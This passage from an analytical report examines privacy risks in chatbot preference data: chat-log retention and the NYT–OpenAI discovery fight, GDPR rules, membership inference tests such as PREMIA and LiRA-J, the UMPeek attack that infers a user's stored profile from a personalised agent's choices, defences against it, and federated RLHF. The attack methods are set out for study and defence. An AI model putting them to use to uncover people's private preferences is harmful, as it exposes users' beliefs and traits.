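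Several kinds of people may see stored chats. Google and OpenAI say that human reviewers read some of them. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information in users' chats. OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared by link, but removed the feature after complaints.

King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, repeated in April that all six developers train on chats by default, and that at least two major chatbots offer no opt-out. Companies have also begun using chats for advertising. According to the same paper, Meta uses them to target adverts on its social networks, and in March 2026 OpenAI was testing adverts chosen to fit the conversation. An opt-out from training doesn't necessarily cover advertising.

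### The developers' case

Developers say they need real conversations to improve their products. OpenAI's policy mentions analysing how people use its services, adding features and conducting research. When Anthropic changed its terms, it argued that users' chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately and make later models better at tasks such as coding.

The PRISM results support part of this case. When Kirk and colleagues drew samples of 100 people, the ranking of the top ten models was mostly noise, and using small samples was more likely to result in choosing a model that left people less satisfied. PRISM also covers only English-speaking crowdworkers. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week, which must include many groups that no paid study will reach. A default setting also keeps a system from learning only the tastes of people who volunteer.

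But a large number of chats doesn't by itself show what any group wants. To learn that, a developer needs to know or infer who belongs to the group, which makes the data more sensitive. The default also leaves out many users, because developers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees to include it, as King and colleagues note. If companies can improve their products without those conversations, they may not need everyone else's either. The goal of building better models also doesn't explain why a company would need to keep a full conversation, linked to an account, for years after training on it.

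### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

Once a company has stored conversations, others can demand them for purposes that neither the company nor its users intended. In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other publishers later brought similar cases. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, the publishers asked for users' conversations. These logs contain prompts and replies, which preference records are also built from.

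On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the company fought the demand and has since restored users' control over their chats.

The two sides also argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers say they asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers.

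OpenAI then offered to run its own search of the sample for conversations that involved the publishers' work, instead of handing over everything. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of 24 November argues that more than 99.99% of the conversations have nothing to do with the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's output, and says the publishers concede this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations out of 20 million. Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November, and she refused to reconsider in December. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

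The courts did consider users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Judge Wang found sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and issuing a protective order that limits how the parties can use the material. She also thought conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. OpenAI says it has complied, and that its access controls are meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant.

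In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, deleting billions of conversations. The publishers call this destroying evidence, but some of the conversations were chats that users had deleted or had asked ChatGPT not to save. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was defending users' privacy, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. In early November 2026, the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

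Nobody has shown that the disclosure harmed a user. But people who chatted with ChatGPT in 2023 had little reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers would receive their conversations, and opting out of training would not have kept those conversations out of the sample. A company can reliably protect user data from such a demand only by not having the data when the demand arrives.

### What removing names protects

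Both PRISM and the court relied on de-identification, the removal of details that tie a record to a person. It protects well against a casual reader, who can't look up a neighbour by name, and it limits the damage if someone steals the file. It protects less well against a reader who already knows something about the person.

Suppose PRISM's profiles recorded only six age bands, three genders, four marital statuses, six levels of education and six kinds of employment. There would be 2,592 possible combinations, but PRISM's representative US sample has only about 300 people. If they were spread evenly, about nine in ten would be the only person with their combination. Real people cluster in the common combinations, which would lower that share, but the actual profiles also include religion, ethnicity and country of birth, which would raise it. Being unique doesn't reveal a person's name, but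 a colleague who knows that a 58-year-old widowed teacher took part could probably find her entry and use her participant number to find all her conversations.

The text can also identify people. The reporters who spoke to Meta's contract workers identified at least one person from the chats they saw. King and Saade note that AI models can sometimes infer who wrote pseudonymous posts, which makes identifying people less work than when a person had to read everything. Microsoft made the most specific commitment in King and colleagues' study, saying that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data before training. Even without these details, a user may be recognisable from the story they tell.

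Removing more text protects people better but can make the data useless. When OpenAI first delivered the 20 million conversations in December 2025, it had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang put the number of logs concerned at 15.4 million, which works out at over 1,200 redactions each, and called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January. OpenAI has also questioned how far anonymisation can be trusted. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of 10 December cites a law review article by Paul Ohm on the "surprising failure" of anonymisation.

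Methods such as variational preference learning need data that show which choices came from the same person, but an observer can use that link to combine many small clues about the person. A developer can replace each name with a number, but removing the number as well would make the data unusable for these methods. Group Preference Optimization, which steers a model towards a group's preferences, needs only the share of the group that chose each answer, so a developer could count the answers and then delete the individual records. The counts can still expose people in very small groups, and keeping only counts doesn't prevent harm to a group as a whole.

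### Political opinions under European law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. California's privacy law, which King and colleagues used as their main yardstick, has a similar list of sensitive information. It includes religious and philosophical beliefs and union membership, but not political opinions.

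The European rule also covers sensitive information that someone can infer from other data. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish details such as their partner's name. The court held that Article 9 applied because the name, though not sensitive in itself, can reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a record that a user preferred the reply in favour of legal abortion probably counts as data about her political or philosophical views. It is less clear whether 67 choices about formality would count before anyone has drawn a conclusion from them. Chat logs also tend to mix sensitive and ordinary data in ways that are hard to separate. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that one sensitive item is enough to bring a whole set of data under the prohibition if the company collected the sensitive and ordinary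 data together and can't separate them.

A company that trains on user data also needs a general legal basis, which King and colleagues say is typically a contract, consent or "legitimate interest". Developers find legitimate interest attractive because it doesn't require users' agreement. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that it can cover AI training. The company must have a lawful and specific aim, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Users can object. But legitimate interest isn't among the exceptions in Article 9, so it doesn't by itself permit training on political opinions.

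In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would state in the GDPR itself that AI development can rest on legitimate interest, and would add a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Even then, the exception would be of little help to a developer who deliberately collects political preferences to steer a model towards a party's voters.

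King and Saade call the GDPR "fundamentally incompatible" with the way developers build these models. That judgement is most convincing for text scraped from the web, because developers usually can't contact the people who wrote it. A company that collects ratings knows who its users are and can ask them, much as Kirk and colleagues did.

The GDPR still covers a record after the person's name is replaced with a number if the record's holder can reasonably link it back to that person. Similarly, the Data Protection Board considers a trained model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in its training data or extract their information by asking it questions.

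## Can others recover people's preferences from a trained or personalised model?

Whether a trained model counts as anonymous under European law depends partly on what an outsider could extract from it. Researchers have measured two ways preferences can leak. Training can leave traces of individual preference pairs in a model, and a personalised assistant's ordinary answers can reveal what it has stored about its user. Both leaks show up clearly in tests, but the tests used fairly small open models or invented users. Neither line of research has extracted the pooled preferences behind a leading commercial model.

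### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, introduced PREMIA, a membership inference test for whether a developer trained a model on a given preference pair. It compares that model with a reference model, ideally the same model as it stood before preference training. For each answer, it divides the probability under the trained model by the probability under the reference model. It then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's:

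$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If training made the preferred answer three times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable, the score is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. For a similar pair that the developer never used, the ratios might be 1.2 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.3. Dividing by the reference model's probability isolates the change that training made, since an answer can have a high probability just because its wording is common.

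The ratios can get very large for long answers. If training makes each of 300 tokens just 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as probable. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) averages the logarithms of the ratios over the tokens, so that a long answer doesn't dominate the score.

### What PREMIA found

Feng and colleagues report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that the developer used gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that the developer didn't use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

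They trained models on two public datasets. Each Stack Exchange pair consists of a question and two answers, and the answer with more votes counts as preferred. In each IMDB pair, which is based on film reviews, the text with positive sentiment counts as preferred. The table shows the AUROC for whole pairs.

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
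| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open LLaMA 3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Open LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

With Mistral-7B trained by DPO on Stack Exchange, PREMIA ranked a preference pair used in training above an unused one 93% of the time (an AUROC of 0.93). The AUROC was 0.80 using only the preferred answer and 0.76 using only the rejected one, so comparing the two answers gives more information than either alone. After PPO, the same test did little better than guessing.

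On IMDB, even DPO caused almost no leakage in the larger models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. Mistral-7B learned to tell preferred from rejected texts with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of one pass through the data. Once a model has learned that positive texts are preferred, it treats used and unused pairs alike and gains little from memorising any of them. The smaller, weaker GPT-2 leaked more on this task.

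If that explanation is right, choices that follow an obvious rule leak less than choices that depend on personal judgement. Data used to steer a model towards a group would then be more likely to leak, because the choices that set a group apart are the ones a general rule doesn't predict. These datasets can't settle the point, because neither test involved one person's private choices. The Stack Exchange labels come from public votes, and the IMDB labels reflect sentiment.

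### Why DPO leaks more than PPO

DPO changes the probabilities that the language model assigns to the two answers in each recorded pair, and PREMIA's score measures those same probabilities. With PPO, the pairs train only the reward model, so information about any particular pair reaches the language model only indirectly.

Feng and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument. They show that DPO tends to fit the preference dataset more closely than PPO does, and that closer fitting makes membership easier to infer. They also show that the risk falls as the number of training records grows. The argument relies on strong simplifications, such as leaving out the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point. It helps explain the experimental results but doesn't guarantee that PPO is safe.

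In this test, PPO leaked less than DPO without producing worse answers. A reward model's average score for Mistral-7B's answers (higher is better) was −1.92 before training, −1.04 after DPO and −0.77 after PPO. Measures of text quality were similar for the two methods.

But PPO also trains a reward model directly on the preference pairs, and Feng and colleagues tested only the language model. Someone who obtained the reward model might find traces of individual pairs in it. This matters for group steering because many methods keep a reward model or preference predictor in use after training, for instance to choose between drafts. A developer who relies on PPO for privacy should therefore probably guard the reward model as carefully as the original data.

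### How far the 0.93 carries over to real attacks

PREMIA needs the probabilities that the trained model assigns to particular answers, and a suitable reference model. Both are often available when an organisation fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result, since anyone can download the starting version. The reference doesn't have to be the exact starting model. When Feng and colleagues tested Open LLaMA 3B and 7B, using each as the reference for the other, the AUROC on Stack Exchange was 0.86 to 0.88. Outsiders can't access the starting model for closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether a similar test could work there.

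The attacker also needs the full text of the pair. A stranger is unlikely to have it, but a former contractor or someone with a stolen log might. A regulator could also use the test, with the developer's cooperation, to check whether the developer had trained on the ratings of people who opted out.

An AUROC does not measure what share of the pairs an attacker checks were used in training. If the scores of used and unused pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 lets an attacker catch about 41% of the used pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unused ones. If half of the candidate pairs were used, 98% of the flagged pairs were in the training data. If only one candidate in a thousand was used, about 4% were. The test is therefore much more dangerous when an attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular pair was used.

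Results also depend on how researchers choose the unused records. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared used and unused texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The researchers ran 18 existing tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. The average AUROC on the models' DPO data was 0.50, which is chance. The most effective tests reached 0.90 on one set of curated mathematics problems, so the models leak some kinds of training data. Without matching the used and unused texts, the AUROC of individual tests changed by up to 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

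The 0.50 in *OLMo-Detect* is compatible with PREMIA's 0.93, because only PREMIA measures how preference training changed the contrast between two answers. In Feng and colleagues' Stack Exchange experiment with Mistral-7B, PREMIA scored 0.80, while six older tests scored 0.54 to 0.60 on the preferred answers. But Feng and colleagues took their used and unused pairs from separate parts of each dataset, and a difference between those parts could have raised PREMIA's score. The near-chance results for PPO on the same data suggest this isn't the main explanation. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety* has a cleaner design, in which used and unused pairs come from the same training pool and differ in whether one of 100 training steps happened to draw them.

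### Audits that train many models

Stronger tests use many reference models instead of PREMIA's one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the best-known of these, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The tester trains many "shadow models", some with the record in question and some without it, then checks whether the real model's score for that record looks more like the scores of the first set or the second. If the scores follow bell curves, no other test that uses the same scores can do better.

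*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (ICLR 2026) adapts LiRA to preference data under the name LiRA-J. It compares the most common preference-training methods across a range of datasets and model families, finds privacy risks in this stage of training, and examines how those risks depend on regularisation (techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely). It recommends that developers audit their models with tests designed for preferences, which fits with the poor results of text-only tests on DPO models.

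LiRA's results on other kinds of data give some reason for caution. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the attack can succeed on language models before preference training, but that its AUROC stays below 0.7 in practical settings. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated the attack's success. Regularising the models well removed much of its advantage without making them less accurate. When few of the tested records had been used in training, a much smaller share of the records it flagged were ones that had been used. The scores still ranked records usefully, so LiRA seems better suited to an auditor looking for the most exposed records than to an attacker who needs to be right about one person.

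Shadow models are also expensive to train. An outsider can train many copies of a small model, but hardly anyone could do so for a leading commercial one. The developer could run such an audit much more easily, at least on a smaller version of its own system.

### Which answer did the person prefer?

Learning that a developer used a record is different from learning which answer the person chose. The invented user asked how to tell her parents that she had stopped going to church. If an attacker already has her prompt and both answers, a membership test reveals only that she contributed to the dataset. Her preference for the advice to wait reveals that she may be afraid of how her parents will react. PREMIA doesn't measure this second leak, because the attacker supplies each pair with the preferred answer already marked.

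A correct guess about a choice isn't necessarily a leak, however. If one answer is rude and the other is helpful, anyone can guess which one the person preferred without looking at a model. A well-trained model will also favour the helpful answer in pairs it has never seen. Jiang and colleagues designed a test that subtracts both effects. They had a simple attack guess the preferred answer from a model's scores, and compared the aligned model with one that had not been trained on the preferences. They did this for training pairs and again for unseen pairs. If $A$ is the share of correct guesses, the memorisation advantage is

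$$\big[A(\text{aligned, training}) - A(\text{prior, training})\big] - \big[A(\text{aligned, unseen}) - A(\text{prior, unseen})\big]$$

where "prior" is the model without preference training. The figures below are invented.

| | Training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | 55% | 55% |
| Aligned model | 75% | 65% |
| Gain | 20 points | 10 points |

The aligned model helps the attacker with unseen pairs too, because it has learned what people generally like. Only the extra 10 points on the training pairs suggest that it memorised individual choices.

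In the real test, standard DPO gave an advantage of 9.8 points on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The advantage was 7.4 points on summaries of Reddit posts and 9.6 points on UltraFeedback, a set of answers to instructions. With PrivDPO, Jiang and colleagues' method for hiding the choice during training, the advantage was below 1 point on all three datasets at a privacy budget of 0.5.

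An average gain of about 10 points over a coin flip could mean that the attacker has a slight edge on every pair. It could also mean that the attacker is nearly certain about one pair in five and is guessing on the rest, since going from a coin flip to certainty adds 50 points. The second case is worse for privacy, especially if the exposed choices are the unusual ones.

The leak could also be larger than these figures suggest. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as a simple sanity check, and a more sophisticated one might recover more. They acknowledge that some open models may have been trained on these public datasets before the experiment. If a prior model had already learned some of the choices, the subtraction would hide part of the leak. On the other hand, standard DPO usually follows a round of training on the preferred answers alone. Some of the measured advantage may come from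 that earlier round, in which case replacing DPO wouldn't remove all of it.

### Inferring a user model from ordinary answers

The second kind of leak can happen even if the model was never trained on the user's data. Many assistants keep a user model, a profile or set of memories that shapes their answers to one person. Developers increasingly store a short summary instead of the full history, which helps protect the original wording. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, cite a test in which summarising key facts cut word-for-word extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%. They studied whether an outsider can still work out what the summary means.

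One possible attack targets an AI agent that deals with other people and companies on a user's behalf. The attacker might be a travel company or a colleague who exchanges messages with the agent. They start with no knowledge of the user and have no access to the user's account or stored records. They can make only ordinary requests, can't ask the agent to reveal its memory, and see only its replies and visible actions.

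The attack, called UMPeek, infers a user's preferences from choices that requests leave to the agent. Suppose someone asks the agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and it suggests only vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or the agent may just have picked popular restaurants nearby. It becomes more likely that the user is vegetarian if the agent later orders vegetarian catering for a meeting, again without instructions about diet, and less likely if it orders steak. UMPeek keeps a claim about the user only if the agent's visible choices support it and none contradicts it.

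Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on four benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, everyday tasks, the use of software tools and questions about long conversations. They connected the same language model, Qwen3-14B, to three memory systems (Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem), which gave about 49,000 test cases. Each attack could include up to 16 requests after the first exchange.

Each attack received an F1 score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of its claims that are correct with the share of the relevant facts it finds. UMPeek scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven other attacks. Its scores ranged from 0.467 to 0.817 across the twelve combinations of benchmark and memory system, so no system prevented the leak. UMPeek's claims also helped predict what the agent would do in other tasks, although its score for this was only 0.289, compared with 0.147 for the best alternative.

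The size of UMPeek's lead reflects the weakness of the other attacks more than it reflects how exposed users are. Several of those attacks try to extract stored text or hidden instructions, which the test made inaccessible. A more informative comparison replaces UMPeek's adaptive choice of follow-ups with a fixed list of about the same length. This lowered the score from 0.651 to 0.281 on a balanced subset of the cases. With the first reply alone, the score was 0.003, so most of the information came from a series of answers that each looked harmless. Only about 63% of the full attack's claims on this subset were correct.

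This threat applies mainly to agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf, because in a chatbot conversation normally only the user sees the personalised answers. The tests also kept the user's stored information fixed while the attacker asked questions, but a real agent might update its memory or stop responding to repeated requests.

Li and colleagues argue that the attack doesn't depend on how a system stores its user model, because the attack uses only behaviour. That seems plausible, but the three memory systems they tested all supply stored memories or facts. They didn't test learned representations, such as the hidden vectors in variational preference learning, or assistants steered by group. If an agent adapted its answers to the political party it thought its user supported, a company dealing with the agent might be able to infer the party in a similar way.

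### Tests on commercial services

Li and colleagues also tried UMPeek on three commercial memory services: Google's Vertex AI Memory Bank, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Memory and the Mem0 Platform. They gave each service the conversation histories of synthetic users and let it select what to store. They then tested 20 facts per service, with at most three requests for each.

The UMPeek attack had an average F1 score of 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. Its lead was clear on the Amazon and Mem0 services, but on Google's, the margins of error overlapped with those of the other attacks. In one case, UMPeek inferred that a user liked travel photography because a request for lesser-known places in Iceland returned suggestions suited to photography.

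The researchers chose only facts that they had confirmed each service had kept, so the score of 0.500 doesn't mean that an attacker could recover half of everything users had told the service. In their test of OpenClaw, a complete personal assistant, the first reply already contained a choice that matched the stored preference in all 25 cases, but they had again selected only preferences that the assistant had retained.

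Jiang and colleagues' examples involve photography, aquariums and cycling, which few people would mind revealing. Exposing a user's religion or politics would do more harm, but those traits could be harder to infer because an agent may act on them less often than on hobbies. UMPeek recovers what a system has stored about one user at a time, not the preference data that a company pooled from many users to train its model. Jiang and colleagues cite research that extracted training data from commercial chatbots, but recovering a passage of text is different from recovering who preferred which answer.

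### What defences cost in usefulness

Li and colleagues tested three defences that work while the agent is answering. PrivacyChecker checks whether a reply would pass on information inappropriately. The theory-of-mind defence has the agent consider how the other party could use the reply. The third, stateful counterfactual exposure control, compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without knowing the user. It adds up the differences over several requests and withholds choices once they would reveal too much.

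The table shows how much UMPeek still recovered with up to 16 follow-ups, averaged over the four benchmarks, and how well the agent did its tasks. Higher task scores are better, but each benchmark has its own scale, so task scores can be compared only within a column.

| Defence | UMPeek's F1 score | PersonaMem-v2 tasks | PersonaLens tasks | ETAPP tasks | LoCoMo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
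| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The UMPeek attack recovered about 90% as much from an agent with the theory-of-mind defence as from an undefended one, about 65% as much with PrivacyChecker, and a little under 40% as much with counterfactual control. The theory-of-mind defence protected least but had the highest task score on three of the four benchmarks. On LoCoMo, PrivacyChecker nearly stopped the attack, cutting UMPeek's score to 0.03, but the agent's task score was only about a quarter of its score under the theory-of-mind defence.

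Counterfactual control worked better because it looked for a difference between the personalised choice and the default one, which is the evidence UMPeek uses. Tracking earlier requests contributed surprisingly little. On a smaller set of cases, UMPeek's score rose only from 0.179 to 0.190 without that tracking, but to 0.242 without the comparison between personalised and default choices. Removing the comparison also made the agent do worse on every benchmark.

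When Li and colleagues made counterfactual control less strict, task scores rose on all four benchmarks and UMPeek recovered more on three of them. No setting stopped the attack while keeping the agent as useful as it was without a defence. In the restaurant example, the agent helps a vegetarian user by choosing places where she can eat, and those choices reveal her diet. To hide her diet from the company taking the booking, the agent would sometimes have to choose as if it didn't know she was vegetarian.

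## Can groups train a shared model without handing over their data?

The defences against UMPeek apply only after a company has collected people's preferences. Federated learning would leave the preferences with the participants, who send a server only model updates or scores. In small experiments, this has worked about as well as pooling the data. It's less clear how much privacy it adds, because most research on group preferences has measured accuracy and fairness but not leakage.

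### PluralLLM

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained GPO's preference predictor, which estimates a group's views from a few of its answers, without pooling the groups' data. They used Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, with each country as one participant, or client, and trained the predictor on 60% of the countries and tested it on the rest. If they kept all 14 countries from the original GPO experiment, about eight took part in training.

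Training goes in rounds:

1. The server sends the current predictor to every training country.
2. Each country randomly picks some of its questions as context and others as targets, and trains the predictor on them. It does this six times.
3. Each country sends back the predictor's new parameters, but no survey answers.
4. The server averages the parameters and starts the next round.

The last step gives larger datasets more weight. If $\theta_g$ stands for the parameters from group $g$ and $|D_g|$ for the size of its dataset, the new shared parameters are

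$$\theta = \sum_g p_g\,\theta_g, \qquad p_g = \frac{|D_g|}{\sum_{g'} |D_{g'}|}$$

Federated averaging, the standard method in the field, averages the parameters each group has trained, weighted by the group's number of data points. Suppose three countries have 1,000, 500 and 500 data points, and training moves one parameter to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively. The server sets the shared parameter to $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.225$. A data point here is a question and answer with the share of the country that chose it, so a country's weight depends on how many questions its people answered, not on its population or the number of people surveyed.

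The federated predictor's average alignment score on the test countries was about 4% higher than a centrally trained predictor's. It was also about equally accurate for different countries, according to a fairness index that is 1 when every group has the same score. However, that index is not very demanding, since two groups with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would still give 0.96.

### Was it really 46% faster?

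Srewa and colleagues report that federated training converged 46% faster than centralised training, because it took 634 rounds rather than 1,180 epochs. But the predictor trains on each country's data once per epoch and six times per round. The federated predictor therefore trained on each country's data 3,804 times before converging, more than three times as often as the centralised one.

Although the federated version uses about three times as much computation, it may well finish sooner because the countries can train at the same time. With eight countries, 1,180 centralised epochs amount to 9,440 turns in sequence. The federated version needs only 3,804 turns in sequence if all eight countries work in parallel, plus the time to send parameters back and forth. The comparison is further complicated because each method counted as converged once it came close to its own final loss, and those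 final losses differed.

The extra training may also explain some of the 4% gain. Both versions ran for 1,300 rounds or epochs, which gave the federated predictor 7,800 passes through each country's data and the centralised one 1,300. A fairer test would give both the same number of passes. Still, the result makes it unlikely that keeping the countries' data apart reduced accuracy by much.

### Sending out answers and getting back scores

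Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback (federated RLHF) trains the language model itself, whereas a predictor only estimates what a group wants. The main designs differ in how much of the work the clients do.

In *FedRLHF*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024) have each client fine-tune its own copy of the model on its own users' feedback. A server then averages the changes. They prove that this process converges, under assumptions they admit are strong for reinforcement learning. In tests on film ratings and reviews, it performed about as well as centralised training. However, every client must be able to train a language model.

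In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), clients train only a small selector that picks the better of two answers. Training runs for 500 rounds, with five or ten clients in each. The server then uses the selector to label new pairs of answers for training the language model.

After PluralLLM, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki used a third method, in which groups do no further training once they have the predictor. The server's language model answers survey questions by estimating the share of people who would choose each option or by ranking the options, and the server sends the answers to every group. Each group runs the predictor on a few of its own survey results, compares the prediction with the model's answer, and returns a reward between 0 and 1, without anyone rating the answer. The server combines the groups' rewards into one number and uses it to update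 the language model with PPO.

### Three rules for combining rewards

The groups' rewards are combined by a formula called an aggregation rule, which determines whose preferences count most. The simplest rule takes the average. The minimum rule takes the lowest reward, so the least satisfied group sets the answer's score. The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far.

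To apply the adaptive rule, the server keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group. After every update, the new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the group's latest average reward. The server then computes a weight for each group and a combined reward $R$ for each answer from the groups' rewards $r_g$:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}, \qquad R = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

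where $N$ is the number of groups. A group whose running score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and one that is 0.2 behind gets 7.4 times as much.

In the invented example below, groups A and B each have a running score of 0.8 and group C has 0.6, so A and B each get a weight of 0.11 and C gets 0.79.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
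| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | **0.77** | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.22 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.50 | **0.30** |

Each rule ranks a different answer highest. Averaging picks answer 1, which two groups love and group C dislikes. The minimum rule picks answer 2, which no group likes much. The adaptive rule picks answer 3 because it suits group C, which has fared worst so far, even though group A is unhappy with it. The adaptive figures are on a lower scale, but this doesn't matter because training rescales rewards within each batch.

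If the fairness index for a batch of answers reaches a set threshold, meaning the groups' rewards are already similar, the server takes the average instead of using the adaptive rule.

### Earlier methods that pool the data

The minimum rule comes from centralised training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with choices from users whose groups are unknown. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best explains that user's choices, retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats. Each PPO step then improves the language model for the group it currently serves worst.

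They tested this on users simulated by GPT-4. When two groups with different tastes were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. Judged by the minority's tastes, a language model trained with such a lopsided reward model beat the original model in only 45% to 46% of comparisons. A model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%, and results for the majority also improved slightly. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure is rough, but the pattern was the same for all three pairs of groups.

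Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO. They look for the model $\pi$ that makes the worst group's loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Their algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it as the group's losses add up. On survey data from several countries, this improved results for the worst-served groups. They concede that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two goals. Their prompts name the group, so the trained model can answer differently for each one.

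MaxMin-RLHF updates the model only for the worst-served group. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki say the same of Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm, but it always gives every group some weight, so it closely resembles the adaptive rule. The bigger difference is that both earlier methods need everyone's data in one place.

### Does the adaptive rule help?

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki compared the adaptive rule with the average, the minimum and the maximum. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and again treated countries as clients.

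When the model had to state percentages, the choice of rule made little difference. With cosine similarity as the reward, the adaptive rule and plain averaging gave identical results on several measures, probably because the adaptive rule in this version switched to averaging when the fairness index reached 0.9. The index for that reward was about 0.99, so the adaptive runs may have used plain averaging most of the time.

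The rules differed more when the model had to rank the options. The researchers graded rankings with a Borda score, which gives credit for each option in the right place and more credit for the top places. With this score as the reward, countries averaged 0.61 under the adaptive rule, 0.58 under averaging and 0.53 under the minimum rule. The adaptive rule was meant to help the worst-served country, but that country scored 0.45 under it and 0.47 under averaging.

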